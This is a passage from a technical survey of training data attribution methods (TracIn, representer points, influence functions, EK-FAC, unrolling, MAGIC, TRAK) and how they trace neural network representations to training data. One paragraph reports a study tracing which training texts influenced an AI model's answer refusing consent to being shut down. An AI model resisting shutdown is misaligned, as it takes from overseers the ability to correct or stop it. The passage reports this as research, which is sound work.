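Other researchers used WikiText-2 to trace the training of small three-layer transformers and find out what individual neurons had learned, without starting from a hypothesis about any of them. They first compared the weight changes for whole batches of 20 texts with the texts in them, and found no recognisable relationship. They then stored a separate change for every text in every batch. The roughly 292,000 changes took up 882 gigabytes, even without the large tables that convert words to and from activations.

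At each step they kept only the 1,000 largest weight changes, about 0.13% of the weights. For each neuron, they collected the texts behind these changes and looked for words unusually frequent in them. One weight had changed most on texts containing "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer". To check such findings, they set a neuron's weights to zero and counted how often the model's predicted next word changed.

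The clearest case was a neuron in the last layer whose weights had moved sharply on texts containing "war". Removing the neuron changed the prediction in 56% of the places where the model predicted "war" either with the neuron or without it. The neuron didn't stand out when the researchers compared activations on the word "war", so the training record led them to a neuron that activations alone had not. In the examples they give, the model predicts "war" only after the neuron is removed, which suggests that the neuron often suppressed this prediction.

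The overall yield was low. Of the 46 neurons the procedure picked out, 23 had some connection to particular words. Those 23 are about 2% of the neurons in this part of the model, and none was in an early layer. Removing one neuron in the first layer changed the predictions of 330 different words, only eight of which had stood out in the training record. The researchers found no way to apply the method to attention heads.

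The successes also call for caution. The researchers tried several rules for choosing words and kept the one that gave sensible results, so the rule may partly fit this model and this data. Even for the "war" neuron, removal changed predictions of "film" about as often as predictions of "war", though the training record had not singled out "film". Keeping only the largest changes also hides any feature that training built from many small ones. The researchers didn't retrain the model without the texts about war to confirm that those texts had produced the neuron.

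### Following the loss instead

A related method, TracIn, asks how each training step changed the loss on a chosen example. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an ideal version in which every step uses one training example. The influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ is the total drop in the loss on $z'$ over all the steps that used $z$:

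$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z')$$

In the small network, the loss on the car is 0.5 at the start, 0.32 after the step on the truck and 0.18 after the step on the car. The truck's influence on the car is therefore 0.18, and the car's influence on itself is 0.14. They add up to the total drop of 0.32 because every change in the loss is assigned to a step. Both influences are positive, whereas Pfahler and Morik's method gave the same two steps negative scores, because TracIn measures whether a step lowered the loss and their method measures whether it pushed towards the final representation.

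The ideal version requires researchers to know the test example while the model is training. It also has no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the members of a batch. Garima and colleagues solve the second problem with an approximation for small steps, in which the influence of $z$ at one step is the inner product of two gradients:

$$\ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z') \approx \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(\theta_t, z)$$

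For the truck and the car, this gives 0.2, close to the true value of 0.18. A batch's gradient is the average of its members' gradients, so the estimate for a batch can be divided among its members. On a small digit classifier, the correlation between the approximate and actual change in loss was 0.978.

TracInCP, the practical version, avoids storing every step by evaluating the gradients only at saved checkpoints and adding up the results. Barez and colleagues warn that this may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because late in training the loss is nearly flat and the gradients are tiny.

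The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. The researchers changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by how much each one influenced its own loss, since a mislabelled image is unusual and the model learns its label mostly from the image itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Two other methods, influence functions and representer points, found fewer than half at the same point. This makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but the test measures only an image's influence on itself, so it doesn't show that TracIn can identify which images shaped the model's answer for a different one.

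According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of these methods, the ideal version has a strong theoretical motivation but makes unrealistic assumptions about training. TracIn approximates it, using checkpoints from ordinary training. TracIn's gradients cover the whole network, so the score includes an example's effect on every layer. But it usually explains only the loss, not the pattern of activations in a layer. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of this detail for models that apply the same block of layers several times in succession. It splits each TracIn score into a separate score for each pass through the block.

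### Splitting by data instead of by steps

Representer points divide a model's output among the training examples without using the history of training at all. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network whose last layer has finished training with a penalty on large weights. At that point the pull of the training examples and the pull of the penalty cancel out exactly. The last layer's weights are then a sum with one term for each example, and so is its output for a new input:

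$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, (f_i \cdot f), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Phi_i}$$

Here $f_i$ and $f$ are the representations of training example $i$ and of the new input in the layer below. The penalty has strength $\lambda$, there are $n$ training examples, and the derivative is the error remaining on example $i$. An example with a positive weight for a class raises that class's score for similar inputs, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

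The negative weights can be informative. In one case, a network classified an antelope as a deer. The training images that counted most strongly against "antelope" showed antelopes alongside larger animals and were labeled as the larger animal.

Yeh and colleagues' formula and Irie and colleagues' split of a batch both multiply an error by a similarity. Irie and colleagues use the errors and inputs from each training step, while Yeh and colleagues use those of the finished model. Yeh and colleagues' formula therefore leaves out the starting weights and the order of the data. If the network learned a great deal from an example early on and now fits it perfectly, the example's remaining error is zero, and so is its weight in the formula. Studying how a representation developed requires Irie and colleagues' version, which includes the training history.

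Representer points, however, take much less computation. Yeh and colleagues can apply them to a finished model by retraining its last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the model's own outputs. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the new outputs matched the old ones almost perfectly. The theorem also covers hidden layers. Garima and colleagues object that retraining the layer produces a different model, so the explanation may not be faithful to the original.

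### Credit for the layers below

Pfahler and Morik's method holds a layer's input fixed at its final value. But that input changed during training, because the layers below were learning at the same time. The method therefore leaves out how a training step affected the layer's representation by improving the layers below it.

A network with one weight in each of two layers shows this. It computes $w_2 w_1 x$ for the input $x = 1$, and both weights start at 1. Step A raises $w_1$ from 1 to 3, and step B then raises $w_2$ from 1 to 2, so the final value is 6. The table gives three ways of dividing the credit.

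| | Contribution with the final input held fixed | Actual change at that step | Fall in the final value if only this change were undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 3 | 1 | |
| Step A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Step B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | |

The first column applies Pfahler and Morik's sum to the second layer. The sum assigns zero contribution to step A, although step A tripled the layer's input, and attributes that step's effect to the starting weights instead.

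The second column avoids this by following the representation itself through training. If $r_s(x)$ is the representation of $x$ after $s$ steps, then

$$r_N(x) = r_0(x) + \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \bigl(r_{s+1}(x) - r_s(x)\bigr)$$

Every difference in this sum is a change that really happened, whichever layer it came from. It is harder to divide each difference among the weights and the training examples. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) does this exactly for a model's output by adding up the output's gradient along a straight line from the weights before the step to the weights after it. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) extends this line of work to curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights move, and finds that curvature alters how much each training example contributes.

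*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete extension so far. It covers ordinary mixed batches and AdamW, a variant of Adam that is used to train many language models and also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The sum includes separate terms for this shrinking and for the untrained network. A corollary applies the same decomposition to the activations of intermediate layers, so the method can credit step A for its contribution.

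Eichin and colleagues checked their sums against three small trained models. With 100 points along each straight line, the sums reproduced every classification the models made. With ten points, they reproduced only 75% of the classifications made by a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113.

Eichin and colleagues also used the scores to study how this transformer learned. It got nearly all its training sums right by about step 800, but reached full accuracy on new sums only at step 1,939. The scores suggested that the middle layers developed a working representation first, and that the input and output layers then adjusted to it. To test this, they copied the attention layer and the first of the two layers after it from the trained model into an otherwise random network. The new network learned to solve unseen sums within 200 steps, without a period of memorising first.

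### A share of the sum is not an effect

The last column of the table shows how much lower the final value would be without each step. Without step A, the final value would be 2 instead of 6, a fall of 4, although step A added only 2 when it happened. The two falls add up to 7, more than the total growth of 5 (from 1 to 6), because each step made the other more effective. The amount each step adds also depends on their order. If step B had come first, it would have added 1 and step A would have added 4, with the same final weights.

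Even the last column is too simple for real training, because later steps respond to earlier ones. In the three-step example, suppose step 2 pushed the first entry too far and step 3 corrected it. Without step 2 there would have been nothing to correct, so step 3's score of $-0.8$ doesn't mean that training would have gone better without step 3. A contribution can also have a large score even though later training cancelled it. No way of dividing the sum can show what would have happened if someone had removed an example or given it a little less weight.

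Eichin and colleagues say that their method is not designed to give causal explanations. They still tested whether its scores for training examples could predict how a model would behave after training on different data. Although the decomposition is exact, its scores predicted this about as well as TracIn's on two image datasets, and slightly worse than those of TRAK, another attribution method. None of the methods did well.

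### Transformers and larger models

In 2021, Pfahler and Morik left open how to extend their method to transformers and to gated recurrent networks, which carry information from one word to the next. *Backward Lens* (2024) explains that in language models, the gradient of a layer is still the product of its input and an error signal. Each weight matrix therefore has the same kind of sum, so the matrices themselves are not the obstacle.

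Attention is harder because it multiplies two learned quantities together. To decide how strongly one word attends to another, a head computes a list of numbers for each word with separate matrices, $Q$ and $K$, and takes the inner product. If both matrices are sums over training steps, the result is a sum over pairs of steps:

$$(Qx)\cdot(Ky) = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} (Q_s x)\cdot(K_t y)$$

Here $Q_s$ and $K_t$ are the changes to the two matrices, with the starting weights counted as step zero. A model with 11,685 updates has about 137 million pairs of steps, and the two steps in a pair with a large score may be far apart in training. Eichin and colleagues follow the representation through training, which gives each step a single share again.

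The remaining obstacle is storage. For a model with 175 billion weights and 700 million training texts, storing the change each text made to every weight would take 490 exabytes at four bytes per number, about 300 million times as much as the CIFAR-10 experiment took. Researchers who work with larger models therefore use a small sample of the steps. Eichin and colleagues applied their method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using the 37 checkpoints from its first phase of training. They didn't have the original batches, so they drew a new batch with the same mix of languages and took one simulated step from each checkpoint. The sums matched the resulting changes in loss almost exactly.

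In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained their own model of the same size on nine languages and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. They used the method to study when the model copies a word and when it translates one. They added up the scores over whole layers and mixed in pairs of translated texts they had constructed for this study.

Both studies show how a type of data would affect the model at a given moment. They don't show which documents produced its existing representations, because the sum leaves out most of the real training steps and the simulated steps used different batches.

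## What it means to hold training data responsible for a representation

Researchers usually hold a document responsible for a representation to the extent that the representation would have been different if the model had been trained without it. In a milder version of this comparison, they consider what would have happened if the document had been given slightly more or less weight in training.

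### The counterfactual definition

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example an importance, a number that multiplies its loss during training. Ordinary training sets every importance to 1, and an importance of 0 removes the example. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights after ordinary training, $\theta_{-z}$ the weights after training without example $z$, and $f$ a number that depends on the weights. The effect of $z$ on $f$ is

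$$f(\theta) - f(\theta_{-z})$$

A researcher studying a representation can let $f$ be a neuron's activation on one photograph, its average activation over many photographs, or the strength of a direction. The definition also covers groups of examples that are removed together.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 new training runs. Most work on training data attribution therefore aims to predict the result without retraining.

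### Deriving the influence function

The influence function is the best-known way to make this prediction. It comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and researchers brought it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation assumes that training finds the one set of weights that minimises the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. Now give $z$ a small extra importance $\epsilon$, so that the best weights become

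$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$ for every small $\epsilon$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z,\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

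Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$, which records how the gradient for each weight changes as each weight moves. The chain rule then gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

The last factor, $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$, is the example's push on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a movement of the weights, which is small where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold the weights in place, and large where the loss is nearly flat. Finally, $\nabla f$ converts this movement into a change in the chosen quantity.

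With this sign convention, a positive influence means that giving $z$ more weight raises $f$. Adding another copy of the example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$ and removing it to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted changes are equal and opposite. Some papers instead define influence as the effect of removing the example, which reverses the sign. When $f$ is a loss, a positive influence means that the example made the model worse. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires checking both how each paper defines influence and whether $f$ is a loss.

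The formula also lets a researcher compute $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ once and then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example, instead of repeating that computationally intensive step for every document.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight $w$, and training fits $w$ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$ for each number $y$. The best weight is their mean, 4, so the input 2 gives an activation of 8. How much of that activation is due to the 10?

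The activation is $f(w) = 2w$, so its gradient is 2. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The influence is $-2 \times 1 \times (-6) = 12$. Removing one of the four examples means $\epsilon = -\tfrac14$, so the predicted change is $-3$ and the predicted activation is 5. But the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true activation without the 10 is 4.

The exact solution shows where the gap comes from. With extra importance $\epsilon$ on the 10, the best weight is

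$$w(\epsilon) = \frac{4 + 10\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}$$

The influence function follows the tangent to this curve at $\epsilon = 0$. It keeps the curvature of the loss at 1, but removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the weight moves further than estimated. Keeping the curvature fixed also causes an error when an example is added. A second copy of the 10 would raise the activation to 10.4, but the estimate is 11.

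For each of the four numbers, the estimated effect of removal is three quarters of the true effect, so the estimates still rank the examples correctly. With a million examples instead of four, the error from this source would be about one part in a million. This error grows when a researcher removes many examples together. With the four numbers, removing both the 1 and the 2 raises the activation by 5, twice the predicted 2.5.

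### Quantities other than the loss

Most applications take $f$ to be a loss or the probability of an answer, but the derivation doesn't require either. *Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses a saliency score, which measures how strongly a classifier's decision depends on one word of its input. The score is itself a gradient, but it still depends on the weights, so the chain rule applies as before.

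Meng and colleagues used classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive. One review said the best way to enjoy a film was to lower your expectations, and the classifier misjudged it because it relied on the word "best". The training examples that most influenced this reliance included the phrases "the best in recent memory" and "another best of the year selection". The researchers replaced one word of a training example at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recomputed the influence to find which word mattered.

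Based on this result, a plausible explanation for the mistake is that the model had not learned to distinguish "best" as praise from "best" in "the best way". But searching the training texts for "best" would have found the same phrases. The examples show that influence functions can be applied to a model's internals, but they are weak evidence that the scores are right.

### From four numbers to 52 billion weights

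In a large network, the Hessian $H$ is too big to store and usually has no inverse. For a model with 52 billion weights, $H$ would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. It has no inverse whenever the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss.

A model that multiplies its input by $a + b$ has this problem. With the same four numbers, every pair that adds up to 4 fits equally well. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Researchers also replace $H$ by the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the weights and so, for common losses, never has negative curvature:

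$$I_f(z) \approx -\nabla f(\theta)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

For the model with $a + b$, the damped formula gives each weight a rate of change of $6/(2+\lambda)$ as the importance of the 10 rises. If $\lambda$ is small, their sum changes at a rate close to 6, as $w$ did. The data determine only the sum, so two runs with different starting weights can end with the same output but different values of $a$. The influence computed for $a$ alone depends on damping, which penalizes large changes. Scores for internal parts of a network can therefore be less certain than scores for its output.

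Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for language models. Until then, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million weights. Iterative methods avoided storing the Hessian but could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

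Their approximation, EK-FAC, uses the fact that an example's gradient for a layer is the product of the layer's input and an error signal. It begins with two assumptions. One is that the gradients of different layers are unrelated, so each layer can have its own matrix. The other is that, within a layer, inputs and error signals vary independently. The layer's matrix is then a product of two small tables, $A$ for the inputs and $S$ for the error signals:

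$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the matrix of all products of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $S$. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each. Inverting $A$ and $S$ is enough to invert $A \otimes S$.

EK-FAC then corrects part of the error that these assumptions introduce. It keeps the main directions (the eigenvectors) of the two tables, collected in $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, but measures afresh how large the gradients are along each combination of directions:

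$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx (Q_A \otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ holds these measured sizes on its diagonal, so damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each of them.

Grosse and colleagues applied this to models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. One test used an AI assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training texts shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise unrelated. For the largest, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer named Hal would like the crew to stay. In larger models, English texts also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same exchange.

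Because EK-FAC handles each layer separately, it can also split a document's score by layer. On average, influence was spread about evenly across layers. The lowest and highest layers responded mostly to wording, and the middle layers to more abstract themes. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* suggests using this kind of detail to find which neurons and circuits produce a pattern of generalisation.

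Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some even more influential texts. They also did not retrain the large models to check the scores.

### When two documents do the same work

Duplicated data is a problem for the definition itself. Web text contains many copies and near-copies, and one may be enough to produce a representation. Suppose a neuron's activation would be 0 if the training data had no copy of a document, 0.9 with one copy and 0.99 with two. If the data has two copies, removing either lowers the activation by 0.09, and removing both lowers it by 0.99.

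The effects of the single copies add up to 0.18, less than a fifth of the pair's effect. An influence function would do even worse, because it uses the slope of the learning curve at two copies. If the curve is $1 - 0.1^k$ for $k$ copies, the slope there is about 0.023, so the predicted effect of removing both is 0.046. A researcher who read only these scores would conclude that the document hardly mattered.

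One repair is to treat the copies as a single training event and remove them together. This works if the researcher knows which documents belong together, which is easy for exact copies and hard for texts that convey the same content in different words. Another is to use Shapley values, which average an example's effect over every order in which the examples could have been added. Each copy would get 0.495, the average of 0.9 and 0.09, and the two shares add up to 0.99. This divides the credit fairly, but 0.495 doesn't match the effect of removing one copy or both. Computing Shapley values exactly also requires training on every possible subset of the data.

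### Effects that pass through other layers

A document can also change a neuron by improving the layers below it. The counterfactual definition counts this indirect effect in full, unlike the contribution scores of Pfahler and Morik.

The exact influence function counts it as well, because $\nabla f$ includes the weights of all the layers below the neuron, but the approximation in EK-FAC can distort it. Suppose the one-weight model instead has two layers, multiplying its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and both weights end at 2. Their product is still 4. As the importance of the 10 rises, the product should rise at a rate of 6. If the formula treats the layers as unrelated, it moves $w_1$ far enough to produce the whole rise alone and does the same for $w_2$, so the predicted rate is 12. Here the error doubles every example's score and doesn't change their ranking, but in a real network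 it could.

Leaving out parts of the network is a more basic problem. Grosse and colleagues used only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately, so their scores omit any effect a document had by changing an attention head, including the formation of induction heads. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out the attention weights of a small language model lowered the accuracy of EK-FAC's estimates from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper treats this loss as acceptable, which is reasonable for scores about outputs but not for a question about an attention head.

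### The charge of fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on networks ranging from very small ones to ResNet-50, a deep image classifier. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Their quality also depended on the penalty on large weights, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and even the choice of test image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues returned to these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) because the reason for the failures was still unclear. They also examined how influence functions are validated.

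The derivation of the classical influence function also requires a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) call the classical formula "theoretically ill-defined and practically unstable" for this reason, and prefer a Bayesian version that needs no inverse Hessian.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gives a more favourable explanation of the gap between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining, which it splits into five parts.

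| Part of the gap | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins from random weights, but the formula describes changes that begin from the trained ones. |
| Proximity | Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones. |
| Non-convergence | Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so some of the change after removing an example comes only from training for longer. |
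| Linearisation | The formula follows a straight line, as in the one-weight model. |
| Solver | Programs only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian. |

In tasks ranging from image classification to language modelling, the gap came mostly from the warm start, proximity and non-convergence. For most of the networks, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function:

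$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the finished model, whether or not it has reached a minimum, and $D_i$ measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's output. The formula describes a model that adjusts to a little more or less of $z$ while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. *If Influence Functions are the Answer* lists finding mislabelled examples as one use for which this is enough. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight data for steering a model's activations, defends the damped formula in the same way.

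The defence explains convincingly what the numbers mean, but it leaves much about a representation's origins unexplained. As with representer points, a document decisive early in training may count for almost nothing in the finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements of a model's representations, which are among the events someone tracing a representation most wants to explain.

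### Differentiating through the whole run

The alternative is to calculate how a small change in an example's importance would have affected every later step. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change with the importance of $z$. For gradient descent with step size $\eta$,

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at that step and the last term appears only at steps that use $z$ (for a batch, it is the example's share of the gradient). The calculation starts from $r_0 = 0$ and ends with the effect on the final weights. Researchers call this unrolled differentiation, or unrolling. It doesn't require the training to have converged, and it counts the ways in which an early example changed what the network learned from later ones.

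The factor $I - \eta H_t$ determines how much of an effect survives each step. With a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.05, 95% survives each step, and less than 1% is left after 100 steps. In a direction where the loss is flat, the effect doesn't fade, so early data can have a lasting effect on weights that later data do not constrain.

Exact unrolling takes a lot of computation because it has to trace the effect through every update. SOURCE, the method of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It then needs one calculation per segment, which is similar to an influence function and can use EK-FAC. SOURCE did especially well against other methods when the network had not converged or had been trained in several stages. *Better Training Data Attribution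 via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states the assumptions this requires within a segment: gradients and curvature must be stable and vary independently of each other. A segment in which a new circuit forms would fit these assumptions poorly.

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. It works backwards from the final model, loading the weights and batch for each step and adding up how each example's importance affected the result. To save memory, it stores only some intermediate states and recomputes the others. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one query and takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

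The method requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in the data leads to a small and predictable change in the influence scores. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it often helps to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

### How well the estimates match retraining

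The standard test is to retrain the model many times, each time without a different random subset of the training data, and compare the actual changes in $f$ with the predicted ones. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score. It is 1 if the method puts all the changes in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC and several existing methods by removing random sets of 1% of the training data. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, while the other methods scored around 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat disadvantages EK-FAC and TRAK, because they predict the average over many training runs and the test used one particular run. MAGIC's scores fell when the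 researchers removed larger shares of the data, as expected for a method that relies on a linear approximation.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) report newer figures in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They also tried to reduce the computation required. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query. Because a single pass can handle a weighted mixture of queries, their method, SPELL, reconstructs each query's scores from a limited number of mixtures. The table gives averages over 500 queries.

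| Model | Method | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | MAGIC, 500 passes | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | SPELL, 100 passes | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on children's stories | MAGIC, 500 passes | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| | SPELL, 100 passes | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Exact derivatives therefore predict the results of retraining very well in these settings, and the older failures came largely from approximation. But the tests are limited as evidence about representations in three ways. In all of them, $f$ was the loss on a test example, not an activation. The language models were fine-tuned from an existing checkpoint, so the scores don't cover pretraining, when most of their representations formed. And removing data at random rarely reveals redundancy. If a document appears twice in the training data, a random 1% of the data includes both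 copies only about once in 10,000 draws, so a method could do well on this test and still miss the importance of duplicates.

### One run or many

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. The question "What if this document had been missing?" is therefore ambiguous. Ilyas and Engstrom ask it about one particular model, and keep the starting weights, the order of the data and all other random choices fixed. Any difference between the runs with and without the document is then due to the data.

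*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence over the whole range of models that the training procedure could have produced. If $\mu$ is the distribution of $f$ over random runs with all the data and $\mu_{-z}$ is the distribution without $z$, the influence of $z$ is a measure of the difference between them, such as the difference in their means or variances, or a distance between the full distributions.

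The choice of measure can change which example matters most. In a small regression task, one data point shifted the average prediction more than any other. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. The team also used unrolling to find handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the prediction. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, unrolling approaches influence functions as training gets longer. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum, which partly answers the objection that the classical derivation doesn't apply to neural networks.

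Which version is better depends on the question. Why a deployed model has a certain feature is a question about one training run. But the result for a single run could be an accident of its starting weights, so finding out whether a kind of data tends to produce that feature means looking at many runs. The two versions are compatible, because averaging the single-run effects over many runs gives the mean effect.

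### Recognising the same neuron in another run

Comparing representations between runs raises a difficulty that comparing outputs doesn't. In the small truck-and-car network, the truck's representation after the first update was $(1.25, 0.75)$, and the second layer subtracted the second activation from the first. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections to the second layer, changes the representation to $(0.75, 1.25)$, but the score is still 0.5 and the network computes the same function for every input. The neurons in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If a retrained network has a different activation at position 2, the data may have changed the neuron, or an equivalent neuron may have ended up at another position.

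A neuron's position in its layer is meaningless in averages over random training runs. Random initialization usually draws the weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution, so over many runs every position has the same distribution of activations. A document's average effect on "neuron 2" would therefore equal its average effect on every other neuron in the layer.

Researchers need a criterion for when neurons in two training runs count as the same. If the runs share starting weights and data order, and the change in the data is small enough that they stay close together, researchers can reasonably match neurons by their position in the network. If the runs drift apart, researchers can instead pair the neurons whose activations agree best over a set of test inputs. But because this method pairs neurons by similarity, it can hide part of the change researchers want to measure,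 and it assigns a partner even to a neuron that no longer has a counterpart.

Researchers can avoid pairing units across runs if they define a unit by what it does. For example, they can look for an induction head in each run, regardless of its position. But they must already know which function they are interested in.

A researcher with no function in mind can choose a quantity that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, such as the inner product of two representations. For the truck and the car, $(1.25, 0.75)$ and $(0, 1.8)$, the inner product is 1.35, and it stays the same when the neurons swap places. The researcher can use such quantities to tell whether removing a document brought the representations of trucks and cars closer together in any run, but not which neuron was responsible.

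## Tracing concepts and attention heads to pretraining data

Two networks that start from different random weights may use different neurons for the same job, but a researcher can look for the same concept in both by training a separate probe on each. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues trained such probes on image classifiers and looked for the training images that had taught the networks the concept. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Chen and colleagues looked for the texts that had produced particular attention heads in language models. Both teams tested their answers by retraining on altered data.

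### Two visual concepts

Konz and colleagues trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, from different random seeds. The training set was about 128,000 photographs, a tenth of ImageNet, which sorts its images into 1,000 classes. With so little data, the networks classified only about 45% of new photographs correctly.

The first concept was snakes, which make up 17 of the classes. The second was a transition from high to low spatial frequency, where fine detail meets a smooth area, such as fur against a plain wall. Earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to such transitions in another classifier, so Konz and colleagues used the photographs that most strongly activated those neurons as their examples.

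They then trained linear probes on several layers, using equal numbers of images with and without the concept. Accuracy rose with depth for the snake probes and peaked in the middle layers for the frequency probes.

A network cut off at some layer, with a probe on top, is a classifier that outputs, for example, "snake" or "not a snake". Any attribution method that explains a classifier's outputs can therefore be applied to the probe's output, and Konz and colleagues used TRAK.

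### How TRAK scores a training image

The most direct way to learn how training images affect an output is to train thousands of models on random subsets of the data and fit a score for each image to the results. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is designed to be nearly as accurate with only a few models. It replaces the network with a much simpler model, for which statisticians already have a formula to estimate each image's effect.

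The output to explain is $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Close to the final weights $\theta^*$, this output is roughly a linear function of the weights:

$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^*) + \nabla f(z;\theta^*)\cdot(\theta - \theta^*)$$

With this approximation, the network becomes a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs are the gradients $\nabla f$, which have one entry for every weight in the network and are therefore far too long to work with. TRAK shortens them by multiplying them by a random matrix $P$, which roughly preserves their inner products:

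$$\phi(z) = P^\top \nabla f(z;\theta^*)$$

The score of training image $i$ for the query $z$ is then

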